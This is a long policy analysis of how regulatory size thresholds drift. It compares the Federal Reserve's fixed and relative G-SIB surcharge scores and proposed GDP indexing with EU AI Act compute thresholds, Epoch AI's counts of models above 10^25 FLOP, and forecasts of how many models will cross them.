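- The main stress-test scenario for 2022 had interest rates falling, which would have made SVB's bonds more valuable.
- Liquidity rules prepare a bank for a difficult month, and SVB faced the loss of most of its deposits in two days.

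Barr's review accepted that tougher requirements might not have prevented the failure, but argued that they would probably have made the bank more resilient. That seems right, because a shortfall in liquid assets in December would at least have clearly broken a rule, and supervisors find it easier to act when a rule has been broken than when they are only worried.

Michelle Bowman, who followed Barr as vice chair in 2025, instead emphasizes unclear authority among supervisors. She commissioned another review, by the Starling Advisory Group, and described its preliminary findings in October 2026. Supervisors knew about SVB's interest-rate and liquidity risks at least nine months before it failed, according to The Ritz Herald's *Fed’s Bowman Calls for Clearer Accountability in Bank Supervision After SVB Lessons*. They had issued 54 formal demands for improvement since 2019, but none dealt with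 those core risks. Bowman attributes this to confusion about who had the authority to decide, and considers the early reports on the failure incomplete.

Both accounts may be biased, since Barr wanted stricter rules for banks of this size and Bowman wants to raise the thresholds. But both found that supervisors had warning signs and responded too slowly, and a better threshold wouldn't have fixed that. A threshold does affect when close supervision starts. SVB only moved to the Federal Reserve's team for large banks in early 2021, so its new supervisors had to get to know the bank in a year when its assets grew by more than 80%.

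Whether the threshold was fixed or indexed mattered less than its level. If Congress had indexed the $50 billion line to nominal GDP from the start, it would have been about $71 billion in 2020, and SVB would have been well above it by the end of that year. If Congress had instead indexed the new lines of $100 billion and $250 billion, SVB, with $212 billion in assets, would still have fallen between them in 2022.

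A share-based measure of global importance would have missed SVB. The Basel sample's total exposures are about $100 trillion, so SVB would have scored about 20 for size. Yet the American authorities decided that its failure threatened the wider banking system, and guaranteed all its deposits, including those above the usual $250,000 insurance limit. Other banks had similar losses and similarly nervous customers, and Signature failed two days after SVB. The Basel score doesn't measure how many other banks have the same weakness.

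### The move to automatic indexing

American regulators have since started to index their dollar thresholds, mainly to relieve banks that cross them only because of inflation and economic growth. In November 2025, the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) adopted a rule that raises some of its thresholds and then adjusts them for consumer prices, normally every two years. These thresholds mostly affect smaller banks. For example, a bank now needs an outside audit of its internal financial controls once it has $5 billion in assets, up from $1 billion. Consumer prices had risen by only about two-thirds since the FDIC set the old figure in 2005, so here too most of the increase was a policy decision made at the same time as the move to indexing.

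The thresholds for large banks have not changed since 2019. *2.25.26 Letter to Prudential Regulators on Indexing* (2026) urged the three federal bank regulators to adopt a common system for indexing them. Banking Dive reported that Bowman had suggested nominal GDP as the index that January. One estimate, in *Bowman’s GDP-linked proposal would lift bank thresholds by 42%*, is that catching up with GDP would raise the thresholds by 41.8%, from $100 billion to about $142 billion and from $250 billion to about $355 billion. Five banks would drop out of the category that starts at $250 billion.

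By October the plan included an adjustment every five years for inflation and economic growth, according to The Standard's *Fed plans to overhaul bank supervision responsibilities, Bowman says*. Bowman discussed the plan again in testimony to Congress on 1 December 2026. According to the summary of that testimony in EconoTimes' *Federal Reserve Nears Basel III Proposal and GSIB Surcharge Framework* (2026), the Federal Reserve is still developing the proposal, which would cover fixed-dollar thresholds in regulations that it issues alone. Bowman said that some thresholds had not changed in four decades, and that leaving them unchanged can raise a bank's costs even if its relative size, complexity and risk stay the same. The proposal is separate from the one to index the Federal Reserve's method 2 scores for the largest banks.

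Her argument fits a bank that grows at the same rate as the economy, but not SVB, which tripled in size in two years. Indexing wouldn't have kept a bank growing that fast below the threshold. Indexing has an advantage here over raising a threshold by a large amount, because it exempts ordinary growth but still covers a bank that grows unusually fast.

The details of indexing can matter as much as the choice of statistic. A bill in the House of Representatives, H.R. 6553, would adjust several Dodd-Frank thresholds by growth in nominal GDP, but only upwards. It would also round any amount of $100 billion or more up to the next multiple of $50 billion, according to Congress Docket's *119 hr 6553*. If GDP grew by 28% over five years, a $250 billion threshold would rise to $320 billion before rounding and $350 billion after, a 40% increase. A $100 billion threshold would rise to $150 billion,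 a 50% increase.

The American Bankers Association, the industry's main trade body, would rather use growth in the banking industry itself. Its proposal in the ABA Banking Journal (2025) would adjust existing thresholds for past industry growth and base future adjustments on industry totals too. If the index is the industry's total assets, an indexed threshold turns into a share-based one. Let A₀ be total assets when the law takes effect and A the total now. A bank with assets x is then above the threshold when

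x > T × (A ÷ A₀), which is the same as x ÷ A > T ÷ A₀.

If a $50 billion threshold were indexed to the industry's total assets, starting from a total of $13 trillion, roughly the American figure in 2010, every bank with more than about 0.4% of the industry's assets would qualify. A lending boom that made every bank bigger and riskier would also raise the threshold. A threshold indexed to GDP would rise more slowly in such a boom, so more banks would come under the tougher rules.

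Dodd-Frank exempted most consumer loans above $50,000 from certain disclosure rules and tied that figure to consumer prices. It will be $76,300 in 2027, according to EconoTimes. The change has caused little argument, probably because it is gradual, with prices rising only a few percent a year. If a bank threshold were adjusted at the Federal Reserve's five-year interval, an economy growing by 5% a year would outgrow it by only about 28% between adjustments. Training compute at the AI frontier, growing fourfold a year, would increase about a thousandfold over the same five years.

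## Two scores for the same eight banks: the Federal Reserve's comparison

Since its 2015 rule, the Federal Reserve has scored the largest American banks by a relative method and by a mostly fixed one. Both scores cover the same eight banks in the same years, so they are the closest thing in banking to a controlled comparison. The two scores moved roughly together from late 2016 to late 2019. Over the next five years, the fixed score rose by 18% and the relative score fell by 3%. In March 2026, the Federal Reserve proposed to lower the fixed score and tie it to economic growth.

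The eight banks are JPMorgan Chase, Bank of America, Citigroup, Wells Fargo, Goldman Sachs, Morgan Stanley, BNY and State Street. Each bank calculates one surcharge from each score and must hold the larger.

### What each score measures

Method 1 scores a bank by its shares of the latest world totals, while method 2 mostly uses fixed coefficients based on the totals for 2012 and 2013. For size, the current coefficient is about 0.044 points per billion dollars. A bank with exposures of $2 trillion gets 88 points for size every year, however much other banks grow.

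The Federal Reserve wanted banks to be able to predict their scores. Under method 1, a bank that cuts its derivatives by a tenth can still score higher if its rivals cut theirs by a fifth. Under method 2, the bank can calculate in advance how much the cut will lower its score.

Banks respond to the scores, though not always as regulators want. The Federal Reserve cites research showing that US G-SIBs reduce their derivatives at year-end more than other banks do.

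Besides fixing the coefficients in method 2, the Federal Reserve doubles the indicator scores, as the Financial Services Forum explains. American surcharges would therefore exceed the Basel ones even with up-to-date coefficients. In 2013, method 1 would have given the bank with $2 trillion about 44 points for size, half its method 2 figure.

Method 2 also replaces the substitutability category with a measure of short-term wholesale funding. This is money a bank borrows for short periods, mostly from other financial firms and large investors, who may stop lending in a crisis. If they do, the bank has to sell assets quickly, which lowers prices and hurts other banks that own similar assets.

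Because of these differences, it makes little sense to compare the two scores' levels. Comparing how they change over time is more informative.

Method 1 alone decides whether a bank is a G-SIB, and a bank calculates method 2 only once it is on the list. The comparison therefore tests how a fixed measure affects how much capital a bank must hold, but provides little direct evidence about which banks make the list. Fixed totals probably wouldn't have changed the list. In the scores for the 2015 rule, the ninth-ranked bank had 51 points, and a rise of a fifth would have taken it to 61, still far below the cutoff of 130.

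An AI threshold has much less room for drift, because at fourfold annual growth, frontier training compute increases by a fifth in about seven weeks.

### The divergence after 2019

From the fourth quarter of 2019 to the fourth quarter of 2024, the eight banks' combined method 2 score rose by 3.4% a year, while their combined method 1 score fell by 0.6% a year. The split coincided with the pandemic, when governments and central banks put large sums into the economy and bank deposits grew quickly. The banks' assets rose well above their earlier trend.

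The Federal Reserve attributes the divergence mainly to how it calculates the scores. Method 1 uses each bank's share of world totals. Those totals have historically grown at about the same rate as the American banks' own figures, so the banks' shares stayed nearly level. Method 2 doesn't adjust for world totals, so the banks' scores rose as their dollar figures grew.

The arithmetic of fixed and relative measures predicts this result. But a fixed measure drifts only when the industry grows, and a regulator who compared the two scores in 2019 would have found little wrong with method 2.

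Part of the 18% has nothing to do with old coefficients. The funding score makes up about 30% of method 2, and the Federal Reserve calculates it as a ratio:

weighted short-term funding ÷ the bank's risk-weighted assets × 350.

The funding score stays the same if a bank's funding and its risk-weighted assets both grow by half. If the funding score had stayed flat after 2019 while the total rose by 18%, its share of the total would have fallen to about 25%. The share was still 28.9% at the end of 2024, so the funding score must have risen too. On these rounded figures, its rise accounts for roughly 4 of the 18 percentage points.

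The Federal Reserve infers from the divergence that "some" of the recent increase in method 2 scores comes from the lack of an adjustment for growth. Its proposal would nevertheless remove an amount equal to the whole gap between the two methods.

### What the Federal Reserve proposed in March 2026

In 2015 the Federal Reserve promised to review the coefficients periodically so that economic growth would not distort the scores. It proposed changes to the surcharge framework in 2023 but never completed them, and it withdrew that proposal when it issued the new one. According to the Financial Services Forum, the promised re-evaluation did not happen until 2026. When revision depends on a regulator's decision, it can take over a decade, even if the regulator knew about the problem from the start and had the power to fix it.

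The new proposal would first divide the existing coefficients by 1.2, a cut of 16.7% that the Federal Reserve sometimes calls a 20% adjustment. The bank with $2 trillion in exposures would get 74 points for size instead of 88. From then on, the coefficients would fall each year in line with nominal US GDP growth.

The Federal Reserve would also stop dividing short-term funding by risk-weighted assets in the funding score, and would multiply the dollar amount of funding by a coefficient. Suppose a bank has $300 billion of weighted short-term funding and $1.5 trillion of risk-weighted assets. Under the current rule, its funding score is 70. If it makes more risky loans and its risk-weighted assets grow to $1.8 trillion, the score falls to 58, even though the bank would have to replace just as much funding in a crisis. Under the proposal, its score would be 69 in both cases.

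This part of the plan turns a relative measure into an absolute one. The Federal Reserve reasons that the damage from a rushed sale of assets depends on how much the bank has to sell, which a ratio to the bank's own assets can hide. The annual GDP index would then apply to the funding coefficient too.

The new coefficient would also reduce funding's weight in the combined method 2 scores from about 30% to 20%. The Federal Reserve says it originally intended 20% but missed that target because it had poor data in 2015.

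Under the proposal, surcharges would rise in smaller steps. At present, a bank whose method 2 score goes from 228 to 232 crosses a band boundary, and its surcharge jumps from 1% to 1.5%. Under the proposal, it would rise from 1.2% to 1.3%. Wide bands make drift in a fixed score more disruptive, because a little ordinary growth can raise a bank's surcharge by half a percentage point one year and not at all the next. Narrow bands make the increases smaller and more frequent but don't reduce the drift.

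Banks would also have to report averages over the year for most figures they now report for a single date. The Federal Reserve estimates that averaging would raise method 2 scores by about 2%. This is a high-end estimate, since it assumes that every year-end dip is an attempt to lower the score.

All the changes together would reduce the eight banks' combined method 2 score by 22% and their surcharges by $23 billion, or 10%. Method 2 now sets the surcharge for all eight banks, but under the proposal method 1 would set it for two of them.

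The lower coefficients and the new funding score contribute about equally to the drop in scores. Regulators are combining a correction for growth with a separate change in how strict the rule is, as Congress did when it raised the $50 billion line.

### One year of the index, worked through

Each autumn the Federal Reserve would publish a GDP growth adjustment, which is average nominal GDP over the last three calendar years divided by average nominal GDP over the three years before the rule took effect. The coefficients would then be divided by this adjustment.

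Suppose the rule takes effect in 2027, and nominal GDP was $30 trillion in 2024 and grows by 5% a year. The figures for 2025, 2026 and 2027 would be $31.5 trillion, $33.1 trillion and $34.7 trillion. The adjustment published in 2028 would be

(31.5 + 33.1 + 34.7) ÷ (30.0 + 31.5 + 33.1) = 1.05.

The size coefficient would fall from 0.0369 to 0.0351 points per billion dollars. What happens to a bank that started with $2 trillion in exposures depends on its own growth:

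| The bank's growth | Exposures | Size score before | Size score after |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $2.00 trillion | 74 | 70 |
| 5%, the same as GDP | $2.10 trillion | 74 | 74 |
| 12% | $2.24 trillion | 74 | 79 |

A bank that outgrows the economy still gets a higher score, even in a year when every other bank grows just as fast.

The proposal would hold the adjustment steady when average GDP falls, to avoid raising capital requirements in a slump. Suppose GDP falls by 4% in 2028 and then stays flat. The three-year average would keep rising slightly at first, because the higher years are still in it, and the adjustment would reach 1.07 in 2030. When the average fell in 2031, the Federal Reserve would keep the adjustment at 1.07. The adjustment would rise again only after average GDP had passed its previous peak, so the formula would not count the recovery as new growth.

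The Federal Reserve also considered indexing the coefficients to consumer prices. This version would have adjusted for all inflation since December 2015, which was 34%, so its first cut to the coefficients would have been deeper than the proposed one. Its later adjustments would have been smaller, because nominal GDP has grown about 2 percentage points a year faster than consumer prices over the past decade. If that difference continues, the GDP version would have the lower coefficients after about six years.

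### Relative to what, and since when?

The Federal Reserve considers systemic risk "inherently a relative concept," but that leaves open what to compare a bank with and when the comparison should start. Different choices lead to very different cutoffs.

| Basis for updating the coefficients | Divide coefficients by | Cut in coefficients | Change in combined method 2 score | Fall in average surcharge (percentage points) |
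|---|---|---|---|---|
| Latest world banking totals in place of 2012–2013 | about 1.13 | 12% | −17% | 0.3 |
| Gap between the two methods since 2019 (the proposal) | 1.2 | 17% | −22% | 0.4 |
| Consumer prices since 2015 | 1.34 | 25% | −30% | 0.6 |
| Growth of a "reference bank" since 2015 | 1.4 | 29% | −33% | 0.7 |
| Nominal GDP from 2015 to 2025 | 1.65 | 39% | −43% | no estimate |
| Nominal GDP since 2012 | 1.91 | 48% | about −51% | 1.0 |

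The score changes include the new funding measure and the other revisions, which are the same in every row. The Federal Reserve published estimates for the first four rows, but the figure of 1.13 is inferred from its estimated change in scores. The reference bank is a hypothetical large bank outside the G-SIB group. The Federal Reserve used it in 2015 to set the size of the surcharges.

The GDP figures for 2015 to 2025 come from *Surcharge of the light-touch brigade*, a commentary on the financial news site Risk.net. The last row uses the Financial Services Forum's figure for economic growth, and the score change in that row is calculated from it by proportion.

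The starting year matters for an index based on GDP. Moving it three years later reduces the cut from 48% to 39%, because the economy grew by 91% from the end of 2012 but by about 65% between 2015 and 2025.

In this case, the result depends more on the choice of measure than on the start year. The Federal Reserve's own measure, the gap between the two methods, is about 20 percentage points whether the count starts in 2014 or 2019, because the scores moved together before 2020.

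The first row of the table repeats the 2015 calculation with new data, so it is the most literal update. It also gives the smallest cut. Closing the gap between the methods would take a divisor of about 1.2. Replacing the outdated world totals gives a divisor of only about 1.13, so some of the gap probably comes from the parts of the two scores that measure different things.

Exchange rates distort even this literal update as a measure of growth. The Basel Committee publishes the world totals in euros. The Federal Reserve converted the original totals at $1.335 per euro, the average for 2011 to 2013, but a euro was worth only about $1.08 in 2023 and 2024. The weaker euro makes the recent totals about a fifth smaller in dollars than they would be at the old rate. At that rate, the divisor would have been about 1.4, the same as for the reference bank.

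An indexed AI threshold would also need a base year, and the choice would matter far more than it does for the banks. If a threshold of 10^25 FLOP rose fourfold a year, starting the index in 2022 instead of 2024 would make the threshold 16 times higher in every later year.

### The arguments over the cut

The Financial Services Forum wants the Federal Reserve to count the full 91% by which the economy has grown since 2012. By its calculation, this would lower the average surcharge for the eight banks from 2.7% to 1.7%, compared with 2.3% under the proposal and 1.4% under the Basel method. Its best argument is that the coefficients come from 2012 and 2013 data, so a full correction should start there, and that a regulator who accepts that future growth should count has no obvious reason to ignore past growth.

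The Forum's figures also show a problem with its remedy. The Forum complains that a bank with a constant share of world banking has seen its size score rise by 29%. Dividing by 1.91 would more than reverse that rise, leaving the bank's size score about a third lower than when the coefficients were new. The Forum can defend this only by arguing that the right comparison is the US economy rather than the world banking total, yet it also praises the Basel method for using market shares.

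Both comparisons are useful because they indicate different kinds of harm. A bank's share of total banking indicates how hard it would be for other banks to take over its business if it failed. Its size relative to GDP indicates how large a rescue or a loss of credit would be for the country dealing with the failure. A bank can become less important by one measure without becoming less important by the other.

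*Surcharge of the light-touch brigade* makes the opposite complaint. It accepts that the coefficients needed an update but objects that the Federal Reserve did not repeat its original method with newer totals. Repeating that method would have lowered the eight banks' surcharges by 2.4% in dollar terms, while the proposal would lower them by 10%.

The greater concern in the commentary *Surcharge of the light-touch brigade* is the proposed indexing of the coefficients to GDP. If the Federal Reserve had indexed them from 2015, they would have been 39.4% lower by 2025. The commentary concludes that the proposal will be far more deregulatory in the future than at first.

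A fall in the coefficients doesn't mean an equal fall in capital. If banks grow as fast as GDP, the index just offsets their growth and their scores stay level. But the commentary is right that the index could loosen the rule over time. World banking totals have grown more slowly in dollars than the US economy. If that continues, an American bank's indexed score will fall every year if the bank only keeps its share of world banking.

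Michael Barr, the Federal Reserve governor who led its review of SVB's failure, objects to the treatment of short-term funding. When the Federal Reserve found that this funding made up 30% of the scores instead of the intended 20%, it treated the difference as a calibration error. According to *Surcharge of the light-touch brigade*, Barr suggests that the banks may have been relying on such funding more than anyone expected, which would be a reason to keep the higher weight. The Federal Reserve has some evidence for its view, since banks were still building their reporting systems when it chose the original formula. But regulators can also learn from better data that a risk is larger than they thought.

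Opponents of any cut to the surcharges can find support in the Federal Reserve's own analysis of costs. The Federal Reserve acknowledges that lower surcharges could make the eight banks less able to withstand losses, make financial crises more likely and more severe, and strengthen the expectation of government rescues. The benefit it cites is cheaper funding for the banks, which could lead to more lending. It concludes that the benefits justify the costs, but it estimates neither in dollars, so the conclusion rests largely on judgement.

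Regulators who think the original surcharge was too low might reasonably let a fixed measure drift, because the surcharge then rises as the banks grow. But the size of the increase depends on inflation and the business cycle. Regulators who want higher surcharges can instead set them openly and explain why.

Better Markets, a group that campaigns for stricter financial regulation, has sued over how the Federal Reserve developed its new capital rules. Perera (2026) reports in *Fed Says Better Markets' Capital Rule Bias Suit Is Premature* that the group accuses Bowman of secretly meeting the heads of large Wall Street banks to manipulate the proposals. The Federal Reserve and Bowman asked the judge in November to dismiss the case, arguing that the rules are still pending. The accusation is unproven and concerns the process more than the arithmetic.

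The banks also disagree with each other about the new funding measure. *Clash of titans* (Volkova, 2026) reports that JPMorgan Chase and Bank of America raised concerns about it, while Goldman Sachs and Morgan Stanley supported it. The proposal helps explain the split. Removing risk-weighted assets from the formula's denominator lowers the scores of banks that have relatively few of them and raises the scores of banks that have many, so it can shift costs between competitors even when the total hardly changes.

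### Where the rule stands in December 2026

The proposal was close to completion at the start of December 2026, but the Federal Reserve had not published a final rule. Bowman told Congress on 1 December that she expected to finalise the surcharge framework and the wider Basel capital rules shortly, but she gave no date, according to EconoTimes. The business magazine Capital's *Fed, banka sermayesi kurallarını yakında nihai hale getirmeyi planlıyor* quotes her as saying the same.

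Portfolio's *Lazít a Fed* (2026) reports that bank executives expect the Federal Reserve to issue the surcharge rule alongside the Basel rules, which Bowman expected to finish before the end of the year. Large banks had pressed for a calculation that would make them look smaller relative to the economy, but executives and lawyers no longer expected major changes to the text. The proposed rule would take effect two calendar quarters after adoption. If the Federal Reserve adopts it in December, it would take effect in mid-2027, and the first GDP adjustment would follow in 2028.

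The gap between US and international requirements has continued to grow. *US-Basel G-Sib surcharge gap widens to biggest on record* (Walker, 2026) reported on 2 December that six US banks faced higher domestic surcharges and that the Federal Reserve's reforms could narrow the gap.

On the Forum's figures, the average American surcharge is 1.3 percentage points above the Basel one, and old coefficients explain only a small part of that gap. The Federal Reserve estimates that using the latest world totals, the new funding measure and its other revisions would lower the average by only 0.3 points. The remaining point or so comes mostly from the 2015 decision to make method 2 stricter, chiefly by doubling the indicator scores. Indexing a requirement can prevent growth alone from tightening it, but doesn't establish whether the original level was right.

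## Counts and forecasts of AI models above each kind of threshold

Nobody publishes a complete count of the AI models above the EU threshold of 10^25 FLOP. The best public list comes from Epoch AI, a nonprofit research institute whose database covers more than 3,700 AI models. It has 33 models above the threshold, compared with four at the end of 2023. As of late November 2026, it had no model released after mid-2025, so the current number is unknown. A forecast from April 2025 puts the total at about 77 by the end of 2026 and 165 by the end of 2028. It also projects only 14 to 16 new models a year within a factor of ten of the largest training run.

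### What Epoch AI has counted

Sorted by release date, the list looks like this:

| Released | New models above 10^25 | Total above 10^25 | Total above 10^26 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| 2024 | 17 | 21 | 0 |
| January to May 2025 | 12 | 33 | 2 |

The institute revises its estimates, so older versions of the list give slightly different totals. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) cites the institute's earlier counts of 24 models at the end of 2024 and about 30 in April 2025.

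The two models above 10^26 are xAI's Grok-3, at 4.6 × 10^26, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, at 1.5 × 10^26. Epoch AI separately estimates a third model, xAI's Grok 4, released in July 2025, at about 5 × 10^26, and in September 2026 still described its training run as the largest known.

Epoch AI went through recent releases from companies with enough hardware to train a model above 10^25 FLOP. It also searched public leaderboards for models that scored at least as well as the weakest model known to be above that threshold. It found another 22 models that it thinks are below the threshold but can't rule out being above it. If all of them were above it, the total for mid-2025 would be 55.

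The list doesn't match the EU's legal category. It includes Llama 4 Behemoth, which Meta was still training when the institute added it, and it includes models whether or not they are on the EU market. Its estimates also mostly leave out fine-tuning, which Epoch AI records separately, according to its methods guide, *Estimation*. Under Recital 111 of the AI Act, fine-tuning and synthetic data generation count as well. A model with a main run of 8 × 10^24 FLOP and another 3 × 10^24 of later training would be above the EU threshold but missing from the list.

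### Twelve models or more than thirty?

In spring 2026, Tech Jacks Solutions published two different counts and credited both to the institute. Its article *12 AI Models Now Exceed the EU AI Act's Systemic Risk Threshold* appeared on 20 April. On 2 May, it reported more than 30 models, but by mid-May its article *EU AI Act Annex III Delay Confirmed* gave the count as 12 again.

The higher number agrees with Epoch AI's own *Data on AI Models*, which already gave "over 30" in September 2025. So nothing suggests that the number of models more than doubled in two weeks.

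The source of the figure of 12 is unclear. The 33 models come from 12 developers, so someone may have mistaken a count of companies for a count of models. But 12 is also the number of models on the list from 2025, so either match could be a coincidence. The figure could also come from a different filter, since DataHub, which hosts a copy of the database, shows separate fields for models "estimated" to be over 10^25 and those that are "maybe" over it.

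These reports also call for caution because the one from 2 May puts growth in frontier training compute at 44-fold a year since 2023, while Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, puts it at fivefold a year since 2020. The 44 may be a misprint for 4.4.

### How Epoch AI estimates compute

If a developer publishes a model's size and the amount of training data, the calculation is simple. For most language models,

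training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training examples × passes through the data.

Parameters are the internal numbers that training adjusts, and the training examples are tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Meta's Llama 3.1-405B has 405 billion parameters and trained once on about 15.6 trillion tokens, so its training took about 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP.

The second method estimates compute from the hardware, by multiplying the number of chips by their rated speed, the length of the training run and the share of the rated speed they reach in practice, usually 30% to 50%. For example, 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips rated at about 10^15 operations per second each, running for 100 days at 40% of that speed, perform about 3.5 × 10^26 operations.

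*Compute-intensive models*, a table of training compute estimates, combines two approaches to estimate the figure for Grok-3. One uses the training time of a 100,000-chip cluster, and the other uses xAI's statement that Grok-3 took about 15 times as much compute as Grok-2. The institute puts Grok-2 at 3.0 × 10^25 FLOP, so the second approach gives about 4.5 × 10^26 FLOP for Grok-3. The two approaches give similar answers, but both depend on what xAI chose to disclose.

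When a developer publishes neither kind of detail, Epoch AI estimates compute from test scores. It fits a curve to the scores of models with known compute, then uses the curve to estimate how much compute a model with a given score probably took. To check the method, it hid the known figures one at a time and tried to recover them. The estimates were wrong by a factor of 2.2 on average. Alibaba's Qwen-2.5 72B took 7.9 × 10^24 FLOP, but the method gave 1.5 × 10^25, which would have wrongly put the model above the EU threshold.

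This method doesn't work for "reasoning" models such as OpenAI's o1, because they do extra computing each time they answer a question, which raises their scores without a matching increase in training. The list includes o1 anyway, because OpenAI had plenty of hardware and probably built it on a model at least as capable as GPT-4o. Eight of the 33 models on the list have no compute figure and were included for similar reasons.

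The database also rates how reliable its entries are. A "confident" figure should be within a factor of 3 of the truth nine times out of ten, a "likely" one within 10, and a "speculative" one within 31. Epoch AI uses GPT-4 as an example of a speculative estimate. GPT-4's figure is 2.1 × 10^25, so the range runs from about 7 × 10^23, far below the EU threshold, to 6.5 × 10^26, which is more than the largest known run. (The list of models above 10^25 uses different labels and rates the same figure as "low-precision", the middle of its three grades.)

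A wide range matters less for a model far above the threshold, such as Grok-3. But twelve models on the list have estimates between 1.0 and 2.2 × 10^25, where an ordinary error could change which side of the threshold they are on. The count for mid-2025 is probably between the low twenties and the low fifties, with 33 as a reasonable middle figure.

### The Kumar and Manning forecast, step by step

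Iyngkarran Kumar of the University of Edinburgh and Sam Manning of the Centre for the Governance of AI wanted to know how many models each kind of threshold would cover by 2028. Their method has four steps:

1. Project the total compute available for AI in each year. Their growth rate is 4.1-fold a year.
2. Set aside the part that goes to training, since companies also need compute to run finished models for customers.
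3. Divide the training compute among models of different sizes, measured by their distance from that year's largest run. Past data show how much usually goes to models near the largest run and how much to smaller ones.
4. Draw individual models at random to match that division, count those above each threshold, and repeat many times with different inputs to get a range.

A hypothetical example shows how this turns compute into a number of models. Suppose all training in one year uses 2 × 10^27 FLOP, and the largest run uses a fifth of that, 4 × 10^26. If models within a factor of ten of the largest run use 80% of the total and average 1.6 × 10^26 FLOP each, there are ten of them. If the total and the largest run both grow fourfold the next year and the proportions stay the same, the group uses four times as much compute, but so does the average model in it, so there are still ten.

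The number above a fixed threshold rises instead, because growth carries the smaller runs past it too.

The main results are:

| Threshold | Median forecast | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 10^25 FLOP, total by the end of 2028 | 165 | 103–306 |
| 10^26 FLOP, total by the end of 2028 | 81 | 45–148 |
| A tenth of the largest run, new models each year from 2025 to 2028 | 14–16 | about 6–35 |

For the end of 2026, the median forecasts are 77 models above 10^25 and 24 above 10^26. The number above 10^25 would more than double in the following two years, because each year adds more models than the one before.

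The steady forecast of 14 to 16 models a year is the main evidence for a frontier-linked threshold, but the steadiness comes partly from an assumption in the method. Step 3 assumes that developers will keep dividing compute between large and small runs much as they did in the past, and if they do, the number of models near the frontier can't change much. The forecast can suggest how large that number might be, but not whether it will stay steady.

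The interval also matters for staffing. A regulator with 35 new models to supervise in a year needs a much larger staff than one with six, and a frontier-linked threshold doesn't fix the number in advance.

### How well such forecasts do

Kumar and Manning tested their method by generating counts for 2020 to 2023, for which the real numbers were already known. This test can reveal a serious mistake in the method, but it provides little evidence of how well the method works for the thresholds now in law, because GPT-4, the first model above 10^25 FLOP, came out only in March 2023.

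Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) tests its forecasting method on past data. With data up to 2022, its forecasts of how many new AI models would exceed each of four high thresholds in 2024 were off by 5 on average. With data up to 2019, they were off by 8.5. These errors are fairly small for forecasts made without any knowledge of ChatGPT, but large compared with the 17 models that passed 10^25 FLOP in 2024.

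Kumar and Manning point out other limits of their forecast. It relies on few data points, especially for the largest training runs, and it covers only "notable" models, those that set a record, attract many citations or users, or matter in some similar way. Nearly every frontier model is notable at release, but most models trained with less compute are not. Epoch AI knew of at least 324 models that were probably above 10^23 FLOP in 2025, but only 84 of them were notable and had a specific compute estimate.

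That gap could become important for the EU threshold. If the frontier keeps growing fivefold a year, 10^25 will be more than three orders of magnitude below it by the end of 2028, about as far below as 10^23 was in 2025. The institute thinks the true number of models that far below the frontier could be at least four times its projection. If the same is true of Kumar and Manning's forecast of 165 notable models, the total could be over 600.

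Not every model counted above a threshold creates new legal obligations in the EU. Some models never reach the EU market. Others are modified versions of existing models, which EU guidelines treat as new only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute.

### Epoch AI's projection

A month after Kumar and Manning, the institute published its own projection with an interactive tool. The projection starts from the largest training run instead of total compute. The institute estimates the size of that run from hardware spending, performance per dollar and the length of training. It then estimates how many notable models developers will release and how close they will come to the largest run.

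| Models above 10^26 FLOP | Kumar and Manning | Epoch AI, median | Epoch AI, low and high scenarios |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start of 2026 | | 10 | |
| End of 2026 | 24 | about 30 | 10 to 80 |
| End of 2027 | | 80 | |
| End of 2028 | 81 | | |
| Start of 2030 | | 235 | 61 to 528 |

The institute's forecast reaches about 80 models one year earlier than Kumar and Manning's, but the two are otherwise close. Their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because both extrapolate from the institute's record of notable models, and any gap in that record will affect both forecasts.

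The low scenario assumes that spending on the largest training run levels off after current construction projects, and the high scenario assumes a trillion-dollar computing cluster by 2030. Even in the low scenario, the number of models above 10^26 FLOP grows about sixfold between the end of 2026 and the start of 2030. Epoch AI therefore concludes that regulators will need either more capacity or a threshold that moves.

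The two studies differ more on models near the frontier. In the institute's median projection, the annual number of models within a factor of ten of the largest training run grows 11% a year and reaches 11 by 2030. That implies six or seven in 2025, less than half of Kumar and Manning's figure. The number could also stay at 3, the historical median, or reach 56 if many companies can afford very large runs. In that case, a frontier-linked threshold would cover more models every year, as a fixed one does.

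### What has happened since

The forecast of 77 models above 10^25 by the end of 2026 is plausible, but nobody can check it properly. The list grew by 12 models in the first five months of 2025. At that pace, it would have reached about 79 by the end of 2026; at the slower pace of 2024, it would have reached about 60. This shows only that the forecast doesn't require a sudden change. *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, April 2026) reported that tens of models were expected to pass the threshold in the following months.

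There is enough hardware to train many models above 10^25 operations. According to Epoch AI, the largest known AI data centre, Colossus 2 in Memphis, has the computing capacity of 1.5 million H100 chips. At 40% of its rated speed, it could perform 10^25 operations in less than five hours. Epoch AI's analysis of its own projection also suggests that once the frontier is far past a threshold, the number of models above it depends less on spending on the largest models than on how many models developers train.

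The forecasts for models above 10^26 FLOP look more doubtful. Both put the number at 24 to 30 by the end of 2026, and only three models have public estimates of training compute that high. Many others may exist without a published estimate, so the gap doesn't refute the forecasts. But there are signs that the largest training runs have grown more slowly than assumed in the forecasts.

One sign is that no training run at 10^27 is known. The institute's median projection was that such models would arrive in early 2026, about a year after the first one at 10^26. Josh You, a data analyst at the institute, later told the news site Transformer that he didn't expect a new pretraining run of that size until 2027. Pretraining is the main run, in which a model learns from a huge body of text before any fine-tuning. According to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, he reasoned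 that a run of 10^27 would take at least 200,000 chips and probably more, while OpenAI had about 500,000 at the start of 2025 and needed many of them to serve customers and run experiments.

The computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown 2.5-fold a year since 2024, according to Epoch AI, well below the 4.1-fold in Kumar and Manning's first step. However, Epoch AI's figure measures new chips, while Kumar and Manning's measures the compute available for AI. The leading developers can also outgrow the market by taking a larger share of it. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* includes an estimate that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI used only 20% to 30% of the world's AI compute in 2025. Anthropic's spending on compute is growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold.

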